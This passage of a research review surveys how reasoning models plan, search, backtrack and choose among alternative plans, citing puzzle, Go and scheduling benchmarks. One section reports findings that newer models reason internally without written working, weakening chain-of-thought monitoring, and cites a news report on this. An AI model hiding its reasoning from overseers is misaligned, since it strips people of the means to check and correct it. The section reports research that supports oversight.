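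The conclusion that models are generally unable to reason is much harder to defend, because accumulating errors could produce a similar collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the probability of success. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve 53% of puzzles with seven disks, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and under 1% with ten. Raju and Netrapalli tested this more directly by giving models a rule for finding which disk to move at each turn and asking for the first part of a ten-disk solution. Accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves, in line with their formula.

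Each move must have become less reliable as disks were added, because a constant error rate can't fully explain the results. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made a mistake about once every 50 moves regardless of puzzle size, it would have finished only about half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. It solved nearly all of them. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models skipped the intermediate positions and went straight to the list of moves. If so, they had no written record of where the disks were, and losing track of them would explain the higher error rate.

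The finding that a supplied algorithm doesn't help also needs a qualification. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the standard recursive method, but the Checker Jumping prompt contained a general backtracking search, which tries moves until it finds a solution. A model following it would still have to do the whole search, so the Checker Jumping test doesn't isolate the ability to carry out known steps.

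*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) isolated the execution of single moves by giving newer models the optimal Checker Jumping strategy and asking for one move per request, showing only the current position. The models made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time, and the difficult steps differed between models. Voting among repeated answers doesn't help at such a step, because the model keeps making the same mistake. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 checkers a side and none with 15. The researchers then had the model write out the next eight moves whenever its answers disagreed, and combined the predictions from overlapping sequences. With this method, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort solved every puzzle with 15 a side and 80% with 17, which take 323 moves. Looking ahead apparently helped the model detect moves that led to a dead end.

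*LEAD* therefore supports the calculation with repair over the one without it. It also fits the argument that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes about text in general. If most errors occur at the roughly 9% of tokens that depend on distant context or broad knowledge, reliability depends on how many of those tokens a task contains and need not fall exponentially with length.

### Long plans and hard searches

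Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a fixed procedure gives every move, so a 255-move solution needs no search. River Crossing with three pairs and a two-person boat takes only 11 moves, but many choices of passengers break the puzzle's rule or lead back to an earlier position.

A larger puzzle can even be easier. With a boat for four, one pair can stay with the boat and take one other pair across on each trip. Every actor always has their own agent present, so no crossing can break the rule. For 100 pairs this takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 moves, and anyone who notices the pattern can write them all down. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where the puzzle is only just solvable and has very few solutions.

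The collapse at a few hundred moves is consistent with the valid plans of more than 500 steps that Corrêa and colleagues obtained. When a simple rule solves the problem, as in the elevator and sandwich tasks, the model only has to avoid mistakes in applying it, and newer reasoning models make far fewer of them.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removes search from Sokoban, a puzzle that normally depends on it. Each level is a corridor one square wide and up to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box between them. The player can only keep going in the same direction, so the model just has to work out how many moves to write. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B handled short corridors, but their performance fell beyond about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely on the longest corridors. The researchers mainly blame miscounting.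 The prompt shows the corridor as a long run of identical characters, and miscounting by one square is enough to make the answer wrong. Some attempts repeated the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

The SokoBench result is better evidence of trouble with counting and keeping track of position than of "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", as the abstract suggests, because the puzzle has no choices. The models also wrote more as the corridors grew longer, whether or not they got the answer right, so the drop in effort in the Apple paper isn't universal.

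Monti and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a planner; the other models they tried couldn't use the tools reliably. GPT-5-mini described each corridor in PDDL, and a program such as Fast Downward found the plan. This helped only modestly. A planner can take over the search, but these corridors didn't require any. Only seven of 320 attempts failed because of a syntax error. In most of the other failures, the description was valid but gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved a different puzzle from the one given.

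### Sliding tiles, 2025 and 2026

The 8-puzzle does need search. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3 × 3 grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable arrangements, none of which needs more than 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on 50 of them, without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle. It usually failed by trying to move a tile that wasn't next to the gap, a sign that it had lost track of the board.

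The researchers then let the models continue from the last valid position up to three times, giving them a description of the mistake and the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking's score rose to 68%. The puzzles it solved took about 24 minutes and 49 moves on average, when 21 moves would have been enough.

In the last experiment, a program listed the valid moves and the model only had to pick one. The program then updated the board and prompted the model again. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence that models plan poorly even when they don't have to track the state. But the design probably hurt performance, because each prompt showed only the current board, the valid moves and the previous move. The model could not see its earlier plan or the positions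 it had already visited. A model that can solve 30% of the puzzles in one response has some ability to plan, which this procedure gave it little chance to use.

Eleven months later, the picture had changed. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, used a larger 4 × 4 board, sometimes with blocked squares, and asked for the shortest complete solution in one response without tools. The main set had 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves. A separate set had 80 boards needing 50 or 60, all with two or three blocked squares. Each model tried every board three times. The extra moves in this table are averages over the plans that reached the goal:

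| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves | Extra moves | Solved, 50–60 moves | Extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 8 | 100% | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 13 | 100% | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 28 | 64% | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 31 | 67% | 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60% | 19 | 10% | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 20 | 12% | 145 |

The four weaker models rarely made an illegal move. Most of their failures were legal plans that ended on the wrong board. They may still have tracked the tiles poorly, because the answer format had changed. In the 2025 study, a model had to name the tile it was moving, so it had to know which tiles were next to the gap. Here it gave only the direction the gap moved. It could lose track of every numbered tile and still write a legal plan, as long as it kept the gap on the board and out of the blocked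 squares.

The top three models never failed, but their plans became wasteful. On boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, GPT-6 Astra used more than twice as many as necessary. People who solve these puzzles by hand often place the tiles row by row, which always works but takes far too many moves. The models seem to have used a similar method, although Cheng and Ling don't report how they found their plans. If so, the models have a rule for reaching the goal at any of the tested sizes, and finding the shortest route is what gets harder with size. The boards may also have been easier than random ones of the same length, because Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its final place. The models therefore never had to move a tile away from its goal.

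## How do they search through possible solutions?

The most direct evidence of how a model searches is its written reasoning, because a finished plan doesn't show how the model found it. For example, GPT-6 Astra may have solved its sliding puzzles row by row, or it may have tried several routes and kept one that worked.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) prints the text that DeepSeek R1 wrote for a Mystery Blocksworld task, in which misleading words replace the usual names. R1 must work out "how to get object c to crave object a", which means putting block c on block a. It lists the starting facts, works through what the actions require, and drafts a four-step plan (lift d off c, put d down, pick up c, put c on a). It then goes through the preconditions again, step by step.

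Other problems produce more obvious trial and error. In the 24 game, the player uses ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, a model may write 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19, reject it, and try other combinations until it reaches 8 × (2 + 13 − 12) = 24.

A model that knows a recipe can skip most of the search. In Blocksworld, one recipe is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This never leads to a dead end and takes at most four actions per block. Trying every possibility would take exponentially more text as the puzzle grew, so the length of a model's written reasoning is a clue to which method it is using. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld-type tasks grew only in proportion to the number of steps. They concluded that it splits the task into small pieces and doesn't search exhaustively.

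### How a program backtracks

Depth-first search is the standard way for a program to do trial and error. It follows one line of choices until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then returns to the most recent choice that still has an untried option. A small production puzzle from *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows how this works. The player starts with one unit each of A, B and C, needs one unit of G, and has five rules:

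- Rule 0: A + B → D
- Rule 1: A + C → X
- Rule 2: C + D → G
- Rule 3: D → E
- Rule 4: C + E → G

Suppose a program happens to try rule 1 first:

| Resources held | What the program does | Untried options on its list |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | uses rule 1 | rule 0 from A, B, C |
| B, X | finds no usable rule and goes back | rule 0 from A, B, C |
| A, B, C | uses rule 0 | none |
| C, D | uses rule 2 | rule 3 from C, D |
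| G | stops at the goal | rule 3 from C, D |

The program also records every state it has visited. If it continued after finding G, it would reach G again through rules 3 and 4 and recognise it. *G-RRM* (2026) describes the same procedure for Sudoku, where the program fills in one cell at a time and undoes its latest digit whenever some empty cell has no valid digit left. If the puzzle has a solution, this search eventually finds it, because the program only abandons a branch after ruling it out.

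A reasoning model has to do all of this in text. To get back from the dead end at B and X, it must recover the earlier state A, B, C from what it has written, avoid rule 1 and identify that rule 0 is still available. This is easy here but error-prone when the earlier state is 20,000 tokens back and the model has tried dozens of branches since.

Training can make a model's record of its search more explicit. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* uses traces in which one marker introduces a new state and another marks a state the search has already reached. A program replays the search and checks the final plan separately, because a model can write a correct plan after an invalid search.

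*Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (2026) counts how often a model fine-tuned to backtrack does so on puzzles about hidden rules for changing strings of bits. The model never backtracked on the simplest puzzles, but it did on 8% of the middle group and 37% of the hardest. It backtracked more than five times on 78 of the 567 hardest puzzles. These counts don't measure how often it returned to the right place.

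### Systematic search and wandering

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argued that the reasoning models of early 2025 did not search systematically. They treat reasoning as a sequence of states, and call it systematic if it has three properties:

- **Validity.** Every move from one state to the next follows the rules of the problem.
- **Effectiveness.** The sequence reaches at least one goal.
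- **Necessity.** Every state helps to reach a goal or to rule out an alternative. If someone could cut a stretch of the reasoning and still have a valid sequence with the same goals and dead ends, that stretch was unnecessary.

In the production puzzle, using rule 1 once is necessary in this sense because it rules out an option, but using it again would add nothing. Oddly, under this definition a search that correctly proves a task unsolvable isn't "systematic", because it never reaches a goal.

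To find out where models break these conditions, Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with standard solution methods. They included the 24 game, counting the islands on a grid, factorising a number and grouping points by distance. The models had to write their reasoning in a fixed format so that a program could compare it with a correct trace. Lu and colleagues identified eight types of error:

| Group | Error | What the model does |
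|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | considers a state outside the problem, such as a position past the end of a string |
| | Procedure omission | skips part of the search or stops too early |
| | Incorrect backtracking | goes back to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | tries something it has already tried |
| | Infinite self-loop | repeats the same few steps without making progress |
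| Evaluation error | State staleness | works from a state that is out of date |
| | Execution error | miscalculates or looks up the wrong value |
| | Unfaithful conclusion | gives an answer that doesn't match its reasoning |

Models showed both kinds of unnecessary exploration in the 24 game with 12, 13, 2 and 8. One tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 at least three times, getting 19 each time, before it gave a correct answer. Marking only the answer would not have revealed this repetition. Another model went back and forth between two candidates about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. State staleness appeared in the grouping task, where a model built new groups from points it had already merged into other groups, which led to further illegal steps.

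Lu and colleagues suggest that many of these errors happen because a language model has no stack and no list of visited states. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have done so by, for example, giving the models such a list. The examples also don't show how common each error is, and the required format may have caused some errors by making the models write in an unfamiliar way.

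In their one quantitative test, six models had to find every distinct ordering of a list that could contain repeated items. The list A, A, B, for example, has three orderings (AAB, ABA and BAA). They measured *solution coverage*, the share of valid orderings that a model found. The models were two small versions of DeepSeek R1 (8 and 14 billion parameters), QwQ-32B, the full DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Coverage fell for all six as the number of orderings grew. It fell sooner for the smaller models, but o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually missed orderings too.

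Part of the drop could come from the length of the answer. The three smallest models could write at most 32,768 tokens. Seven different items have 5,040 orderings, and listing them takes more than 35,000 tokens even at one token per item, so these models could not have listed them all, however they searched. The task also demands more than most planning does, since someone who needs one feasible delivery plan can ignore the thousands of others. Covering every possibility matters mainly for proving that a plan is the best one or that no plan exists.

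### What skipped branches cost

Lu and colleagues use a formula to explain why a model that wanders can still look good on small problems. They imagine a tree in which every choice has two options. The tree has depth d, and m of its endpoints are solutions. A systematic search explores both options at every choice. A wandering model sometimes overlooks one, along with everything beyond it. If q is the probability that it overlooks nothing at a given choice, its chance of finding at least one solution is

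P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

Here q^(d−1) is the chance that the model keeps every branch leading to one particular solution. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of missing that solution, and raising the result to the power m gives the chance of missing all of them. With q = 0.95, the formula gives:

| Depth d | One solution | Eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 38% | 98% |
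| 50 | 8% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

When a problem has eight solutions, a model that overlooks something at one choice in twenty looks almost perfect up to a depth of about 20, so a benchmark of such problems would hide the weakness. This can also cause a sudden collapse like the one Shojaee and colleagues found in Tower of Hanoi, although Hanoi needs no search if the model knows the method.

The numbers depend on some doubtful assumptions. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but solutions in a tree share branches. Suppose d = 20 and the eight solutions differ only in their last three choices. They then share the first 16 choices, so one mistake there rules out all eight. The chance of success is at most 0.95^16, or 44%, compared with the formula's 98%.

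The formula is also too pessimistic because it assumes that the model needed every branch it overlooked. If the model is equally likely to overlook either option, it loses the branch leading to a given solution only half the time. That correction alone raises the success rate for eight solutions at a depth of 50 from 49% to 93%.

The formula also assumes that the model can take more than d × 2^d steps, enough to explore everything it doesn't overlook. At a depth of 50, that is about 56 quadrillion steps. No reasoning model can write that much, and running that many steps would be hard for a conventional program too. On a problem this large, which branches a model explores first matters more than whether it would eventually cover them all.

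### What later models do

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well newer models choose among branches, using 600 life-and-death problems from the board game Go. In these problems, the player has to find the move that saves or captures a group of stones whatever the opponent replies. In one version of the task, the model picked from four possible first moves, and in the other it had to find the move itself. The researchers turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered, the replies it examined and its judgements of the results.

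They also ran two conventional programs. Monte Carlo tree search, which had no knowledge of good moves, represents unguided search. KataGo is a strong Go program whose neural network suggests promising moves. Each had a budget of 200 simulated games or visits per problem. This table shows how often each system chose a correct first move:

| System | Easy, four choices | Easy, open | Hard, four choices | Hard, open |
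|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32% | 17% | 34% | 5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 43% |

Guessing among four moves would give 25%, so the models showed little ability on the hard problems even when given the choices. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than KataGo on easy open problems, which somewhat undercuts the paper's claim that even frontier models lag far behind KataGo.

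On an easy open problem, Kimi-K2.5 wrote about 31,000 tokens containing only about 25 moves and judgements. The unguided program built a search tree of nearly 8,000 nodes but found the right move far less often, because the model usually looked at better moves. When models failed, they often hadn't considered the right move or had considered it only briefly. Bai and colleagues also found that models sometimes lost track of the board or repeated the same reasoning.

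Choosing a good direction can also help at the start of each reasoning step. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger model chose only the first token of each step for a smaller model. These tokens made up 2.9% of the text, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%.

*TsuGO* has limits as a test of planning, partly because Go has an opponent, unlike the planning tasks discussed so far. Bai and colleagues' measure of search efficiency gives a higher score to models that consider the correct move first, so it partly measures knowledge of Go. A language model extracted the search trees. It agreed with human experts 93–98% of the time on a sample, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it had only a summary of the reasoning to work from. The test included no GPT or Claude models. The models it did cover search narrowly and rely on recognising good candidate moves, and they do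 badly when they don't recognise one. These results update Lu and colleagues' account but don't settle whether the best models of late 2026 still wander.

### Search that never reaches the page

A model can also consider an answer and reject it without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found evidence of this in Huginn-0125, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. In this study, it ran the same four layers 30 times before it answered. It was trained with varying numbers of loops and can answer after any of them, so the researchers could measure the probability of each possible answer after every loop.

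Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. In one, the model had to classify starfish after being told that they aren't fish. At first it gave all the options similar probabilities. It then favored "fish" for a while before switching to "echinoderm", the correct answer. Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops in a row and a different one later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. If the model had been abandoning wrong options at random, that figure would be about 33%.

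The model's probabilities took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out. The model therefore wasn't just running through a fixed routine.

Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer, though. Accuracy was 34% higher with backtracking than without it, and Cui and Ye take this as evidence that revising helped. But the questions on which the model switched may have differed from the rest, and the researchers did not block the switches to see whether accuracy fell. The task is also far simpler than planning, because the model had four fixed options and never had to come up with a candidate, keep track of a changing state or return to an earlier one.

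In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models choose a later word in advance and write towards it. Earlier research had found this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers asked the model to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its internal representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

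Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. An internal feature counts as planning if it promotes a word that comes later, and if suppressing it early removes that word and changes the words in between. Given the same rhyme, Google's small Gemma-2-2B also ended its line with "habit" but failed the test. The features for that word had an effect only at the last moment, so the model seems to have improvised.

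On short programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index 1. A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma several tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On similar tasks, and even from one token to the next, the model switched between planning and improvising.

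The experiment tested planning over a few words in Gemma-2-2B, which isn't a reasoning model, and didn't involve comparing whole plans. But together with the study of Huginn-0125, it shows that a model can choose a goal or drop a candidate without mentioning it in its output.

### Does the text carry the computation?

The written reasoning therefore leaves things out, and newer models can leave out more. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*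 (2026) links this ability to better base models (the models before reasoning training) and some changes in architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, names the looped design reported for GPT-6 Astra as one such change.

Researchers also disagree about what the visible text does. In the simplest view, the text is the search itself, so when the model writes "try r1" and finds a dead end, it goes back because of what it wrote. Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which also produced PlanBench, rejects this view. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* argues that phrases such as "Hmm" and "let me check" resemble human thought because the model learned to produce such text. A sentence about checking a plan therefore does not prove that the model checked it.

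*Beyond Semantics* (2025) trained small models (0.5 billion parameters) from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. The training examples included the steps of an A* search, called a trace, so a program could check whether each model's intermediate text described a valid search. Even models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Models trained on mazes paired with traces from different mazes did about as well as the others.

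That result is strong evidence that intermediate text can help without meaning what it appears to mean, but weaker evidence that this happens in DeepSeek R1 or GPT-6 Astra. The maze models learned by copying traces, while reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct answers, which could favor text that the model actually uses. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on mazes may also find its paths in a way that doesn't apply to other problems.

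*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position in between. It compares the text to the saved state of a computer program, which contains what the program needs to continue but doesn't have to explain how the program got there. On this view, the text matters because changing it would change what the model does next. But the text can still leave out most of the computation, and the model may use words in ways a human reader wouldn't guess.

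This fits the planning results better than either extreme. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so in a long search it has to carry intermediate results forward in what it writes. Lawsen's observation about Tower of Hanoi is consistent with this, since the models that went wrong were those that skipped the intermediate positions. But Cui and Ye suggest that written reasoning may be "a lossy narration" of a search that happens elsewhere, which could well be true on short problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) called the science "far from settled" in July. A direct test would be to change a state midway through a model's reasoning, such as the position of one block, and see whether the rest of the plan reflects the change.

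## Can they generate different plans and choose the best?

A model can search through alternatives within one response, or a user can ask it for several complete plans and keep the best one. Asking for several plans helps only if they differ in ways that matter and a person or program can tell which is best. A model may be good at producing alternatives and bad at ranking them, or the reverse, so the two abilities need to be measured separately.

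### How different are two plans?

A simple measure compares the actions in the two plans:

difference = 1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan)

In the earlier delivery example, one plan goes straight from Paris to London and another goes through Calais. Both plans include loading and unloading the package, but the direct plan has one drive and the other has two. They share two of the five distinct actions, so the difference is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

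This measure can be a very poor guide to which differences matter. If the firm has two identical trucks, a plan that uses the second truck shares no actions with a plan that uses the first, so their difference is 1, the maximum, although the customer would never notice. The measure also ignores order, so two schedules with the same actions in a different order have a difference of 0, even if one finishes a day earlier.

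Comparing plans by their outcomes, such as cost, finishing time or the roads used, avoids both problems, but which outcome to compare depends on why the user wants alternatives. Someone who needs a backup in case the Calais road closes wants a plan that avoids that road, even if it costs the same as the original.

### The chance that one of several attempts succeeds

Most experiments measure something simpler, called *pass@k*, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by collecting n attempts at a problem, counting the c correct ones, and working out how often a random group of k would include at least one of them:

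pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model writes ten plans and two are valid, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or 78%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A high pass@k doesn't prove that the plans vary, because a model that always chooses the same route but makes a careless mistake in half its attempts will also score well.

pass@k also assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt. Suppose a model writes five plans for each of 100 tasks. Of all these plans, 40% are feasible, and 80 tasks have at least one feasible plan. If the model then chooses a feasible plan for 50 tasks, the gap between what it produced and what it chose is 80 − 50 = 30 points. Choosing at random would have succeeded on about 40 tasks, so the model's judgement gained only 10 of the 40 points available. A validator could close this gap completely, but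 it could do nothing for the 20 tasks with no feasible plan.

### How training can narrow the range

Reasoning training tends to raise pass@1, but several studies have found that it can lower pass@k when k is large. The trained model is more likely to succeed on one attempt and less likely to succeed on any of, say, 64. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, looked for the cause in the training data. (Their "coverage" means pass@k, not the solution coverage that Lu and colleagues measured.)

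Their main experiment uses a small dependency problem. In one example, the model has to find x, given n = 10 and a list of equations defining two chains of variables that both start from n. One chain adds 12 to get m, then 3 to get k and 4 to get h. The other adds 19 to get l, then 17 to get j and 2 to get x.

Starting from n, a model can calculate either m or l next, but only l leads to the answer, x = 48. Working backwards from x involves no such choice, because x depends on j, j on l, and l on n. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 longer problems of this kind, each with two branches. One version of the training solutions worked forwards and the other backwards. The forward solutions always took the correct branch without explaining why.

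With the backward solutions, both models soon reached a nearly perfect pass@k for every k. With the forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The models had become very confident about which branch to take, even when they were wrong. Reordering the equations could change the branch they chose, although the order made no difference to the problem.

Such confidence can remove most of the benefit of making several attempts. If a model picks between two branches at random, it is right on 50% of single attempts (pass@1), and at least one of eight attempts is right 99.6% of the time (pass@8). Suppose training makes it pick one branch 99% of the time, but this is the correct branch on only half of the problems. Pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@8 drops to about 54% because the extra attempts mostly repeat the same guess.

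Nguyen and colleagues call such a choice a "fork in the road". Several continuations look reasonable, and nothing in the training example explains why one is better. They also tried forward solutions that began with a reason for the choice, and pass@32 was then 100% for both models at the end of training. This supports their explanation, but the added reason lists the variables that the answer depends on, starting from the answer. The model therefore works backwards before it commits to a branch, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of reasoning backwards.

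The same narrowing appeared when the researchers continued training with the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1, again with forward solutions but not with backward ones.

A similar effect appeared in school-level mathematics. Half of the training solutions were in ordinary language and half were Python programs. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, pass@k for large k eventually fell sharply. When each problem came with both kinds, it fell only slightly. The overall mix was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the model saw alternatives for the *same* problem. This suggests that including several good approaches to each problem in the training data could limit the decline.

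### Recovering the lost alternatives

Some of the lost variety can also be recovered without further training. A model's first word often determines its approach. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's output added two numbers in base 7 incorrectly, but when the researchers made its reasoning start with "Okay", it checked its work at length and got the right answer. The same opening hurt a smaller model, which correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when its reasoning began with "The" but reasoned its way to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki, when it began with "Okay".

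Nguyen and colleagues therefore had models start from eight likely opening words instead of always using the default. This raised pass@k late in training, so the models could still produce the alternatives. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works better than raising the temperature, the usual way to get more varied answers, which makes unlikely words more probable. Early in training, Qwen's pass@8 was 73% with varied openings and 62% with a higher temperature. But after eight passes through the data, when lack of variety had become a problem, the scores were 73% and 72%.

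The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-6 Astra, and were mostly trained on worked examples instead of by reinforcement learning. The experiments also don't measure variety in plans directly. Each graph problem has only one correct route, and the mathematics experiment compares prose with code. Lu and colleagues came closer by having models list every ordering of some items, all of which were valid, but reordering a list isn't much like devising a different way to run a project. A better test would be to have a model write 20 plans for the same job, discard the infeasible ones, and count how many differ in route, resources or timing. Running this test on the same model before and after reasoning training would show whether the narrowing affects plans too.

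### Choosing with a score

The simplest selection method is *best-of-N*, in which the model makes N independent attempts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. For a PDDL task, a validator removes the invalid plans and a few lines of code pick the one that does best on the task's metric, so the model doesn't have to judge the plans itself.

Making several attempts can greatly raise the chance of getting a shortest plan. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote a shortest plan for 21% of the Blocksworld tasks with one target block per tower. If it had a 21% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, five attempts would include a shortest plan 69% of the time. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model tends to keep succeeding on easy tasks and failing on hard ones. The program also couldn't determine whether the shortest plan it had was the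 shortest possible.

*Generating and then selecting* wastes the good parts of rejected plans. *Evolutionary refinement* tries to reuse them. An early example for planning is Google DeepMind's Mind Evolution, from January 2025. A language model writes a set of candidate plans, a program scores them and describes their faults, and the model combines and revises the better ones over several generations. With Gemini 1.5 models, the method solved more than 98% of the tasks in two benchmarks of everyday planning, such as trips and meetings, without a formal solver. But it needed a program written to score each type of plan, so the results are little evidence of whether the model could evaluate the plans itself.

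When no program is available to score the answers, a common substitute is a majority vote, in which the most frequent answer wins. Voting helps if the right answer is the most common one, and otherwise lowers accuracy. If a model choosing between two options is right 60% of the time, a vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, even though at least one of the five attempts is right 92% of the time. Voting is also awkward for complete plans, because five good plans may all be different and get one vote each.

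### When several attempts did worse than one

A vote of this kind seems to have backfired in a scheduling experiment. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) simulates factories in which jobs arrive over time, machines break down and deadlines may change. Each job has several operations in a fixed order. Each time a decision is due, the model chooses which operation to start next and on which machine, rather than writing a full schedule in advance.

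The researchers compared three ways of making these decisions on a set of 70 simulated factories. In each case, the model saw the state of the machines and some statistics, such as queue lengths. The score is how much longer the schedule took than the best one anyone found for the same factory, so lower is better:

| Method | Average excess time | Standard error (points) | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
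| One attempt with step-by-step reasoning | 0.7% | 0.1 | 6.9 million |
| Reasoning, then self-criticism | 1.7% | 1.0 | 14.5 million |
| "Best of N" | 2.7% | 1.5 | 7.8 million |

The label "best of N" in this table is misleading. The method sampled several actions from the model at a higher temperature and chose the most common one, without estimating which would lead to the shortest schedule. The result is therefore evidence against voting on each decision, but it doesn't measure how well best-of-N works with a real score.

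It isn't strong evidence against voting either. The difference between 0.7% and 2.7% is only slightly larger than the second figure's standard error, which probably reflects a few very bad schedules. A single schedule twice as long as the best one would add about 1.4 points to the average over 70 factories and about as much to the standard error. The voting method also used only 13% more tokens than the single attempt, so the extra suggestions must have been few or short. The paper doesn't state how many suggestions there were or which model was used for this comparison.

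Another experiment by Cao and colleagues came closer to choosing by score. The model could test options before choosing, using a tool that simulated a possible action and estimated when the work would finish. Its schedules were 2.0% longer than the best, compared with 1.9% for step-by-step reasoning without the tool. The standard errors were about one point, so neither method was clearly better, but using the tool took about three times as many tokens. The model had to decide which options to test and how to use the estimates, whereas a program would have tested them all and picked the best.

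Extra information didn't reliably help the model choose, either. When the researchers added details of the factory's design, such as likely bottlenecks, the average excess rose from 0.7% to 1.7%, which they call an "observability paradox". A few bad schedules may again explain much of the increase, since the median rose only from 0.25% to 0.35%. In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, no single addition clearly made schedules worse on average.

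Cao and colleagues also compared ten models with 24 simple rules that factories can use without AI, such as starting the most recently arrived job first. The models' schedules were 1.0% to 1.9% longer than the best, compared with 1.1% for the best rule and over 51% for the worst. Qwen3-8B did best among the models, but its lead over the best rule was too small to be meaningful. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because the researchers could identify the best of the 24 only after running them all, though a factory manager could run the same simulations and use the winning rule at almost no cost. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the prompts in this comparison didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to what the best reasoning models of late 2026 can do.

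### Choosing without a score

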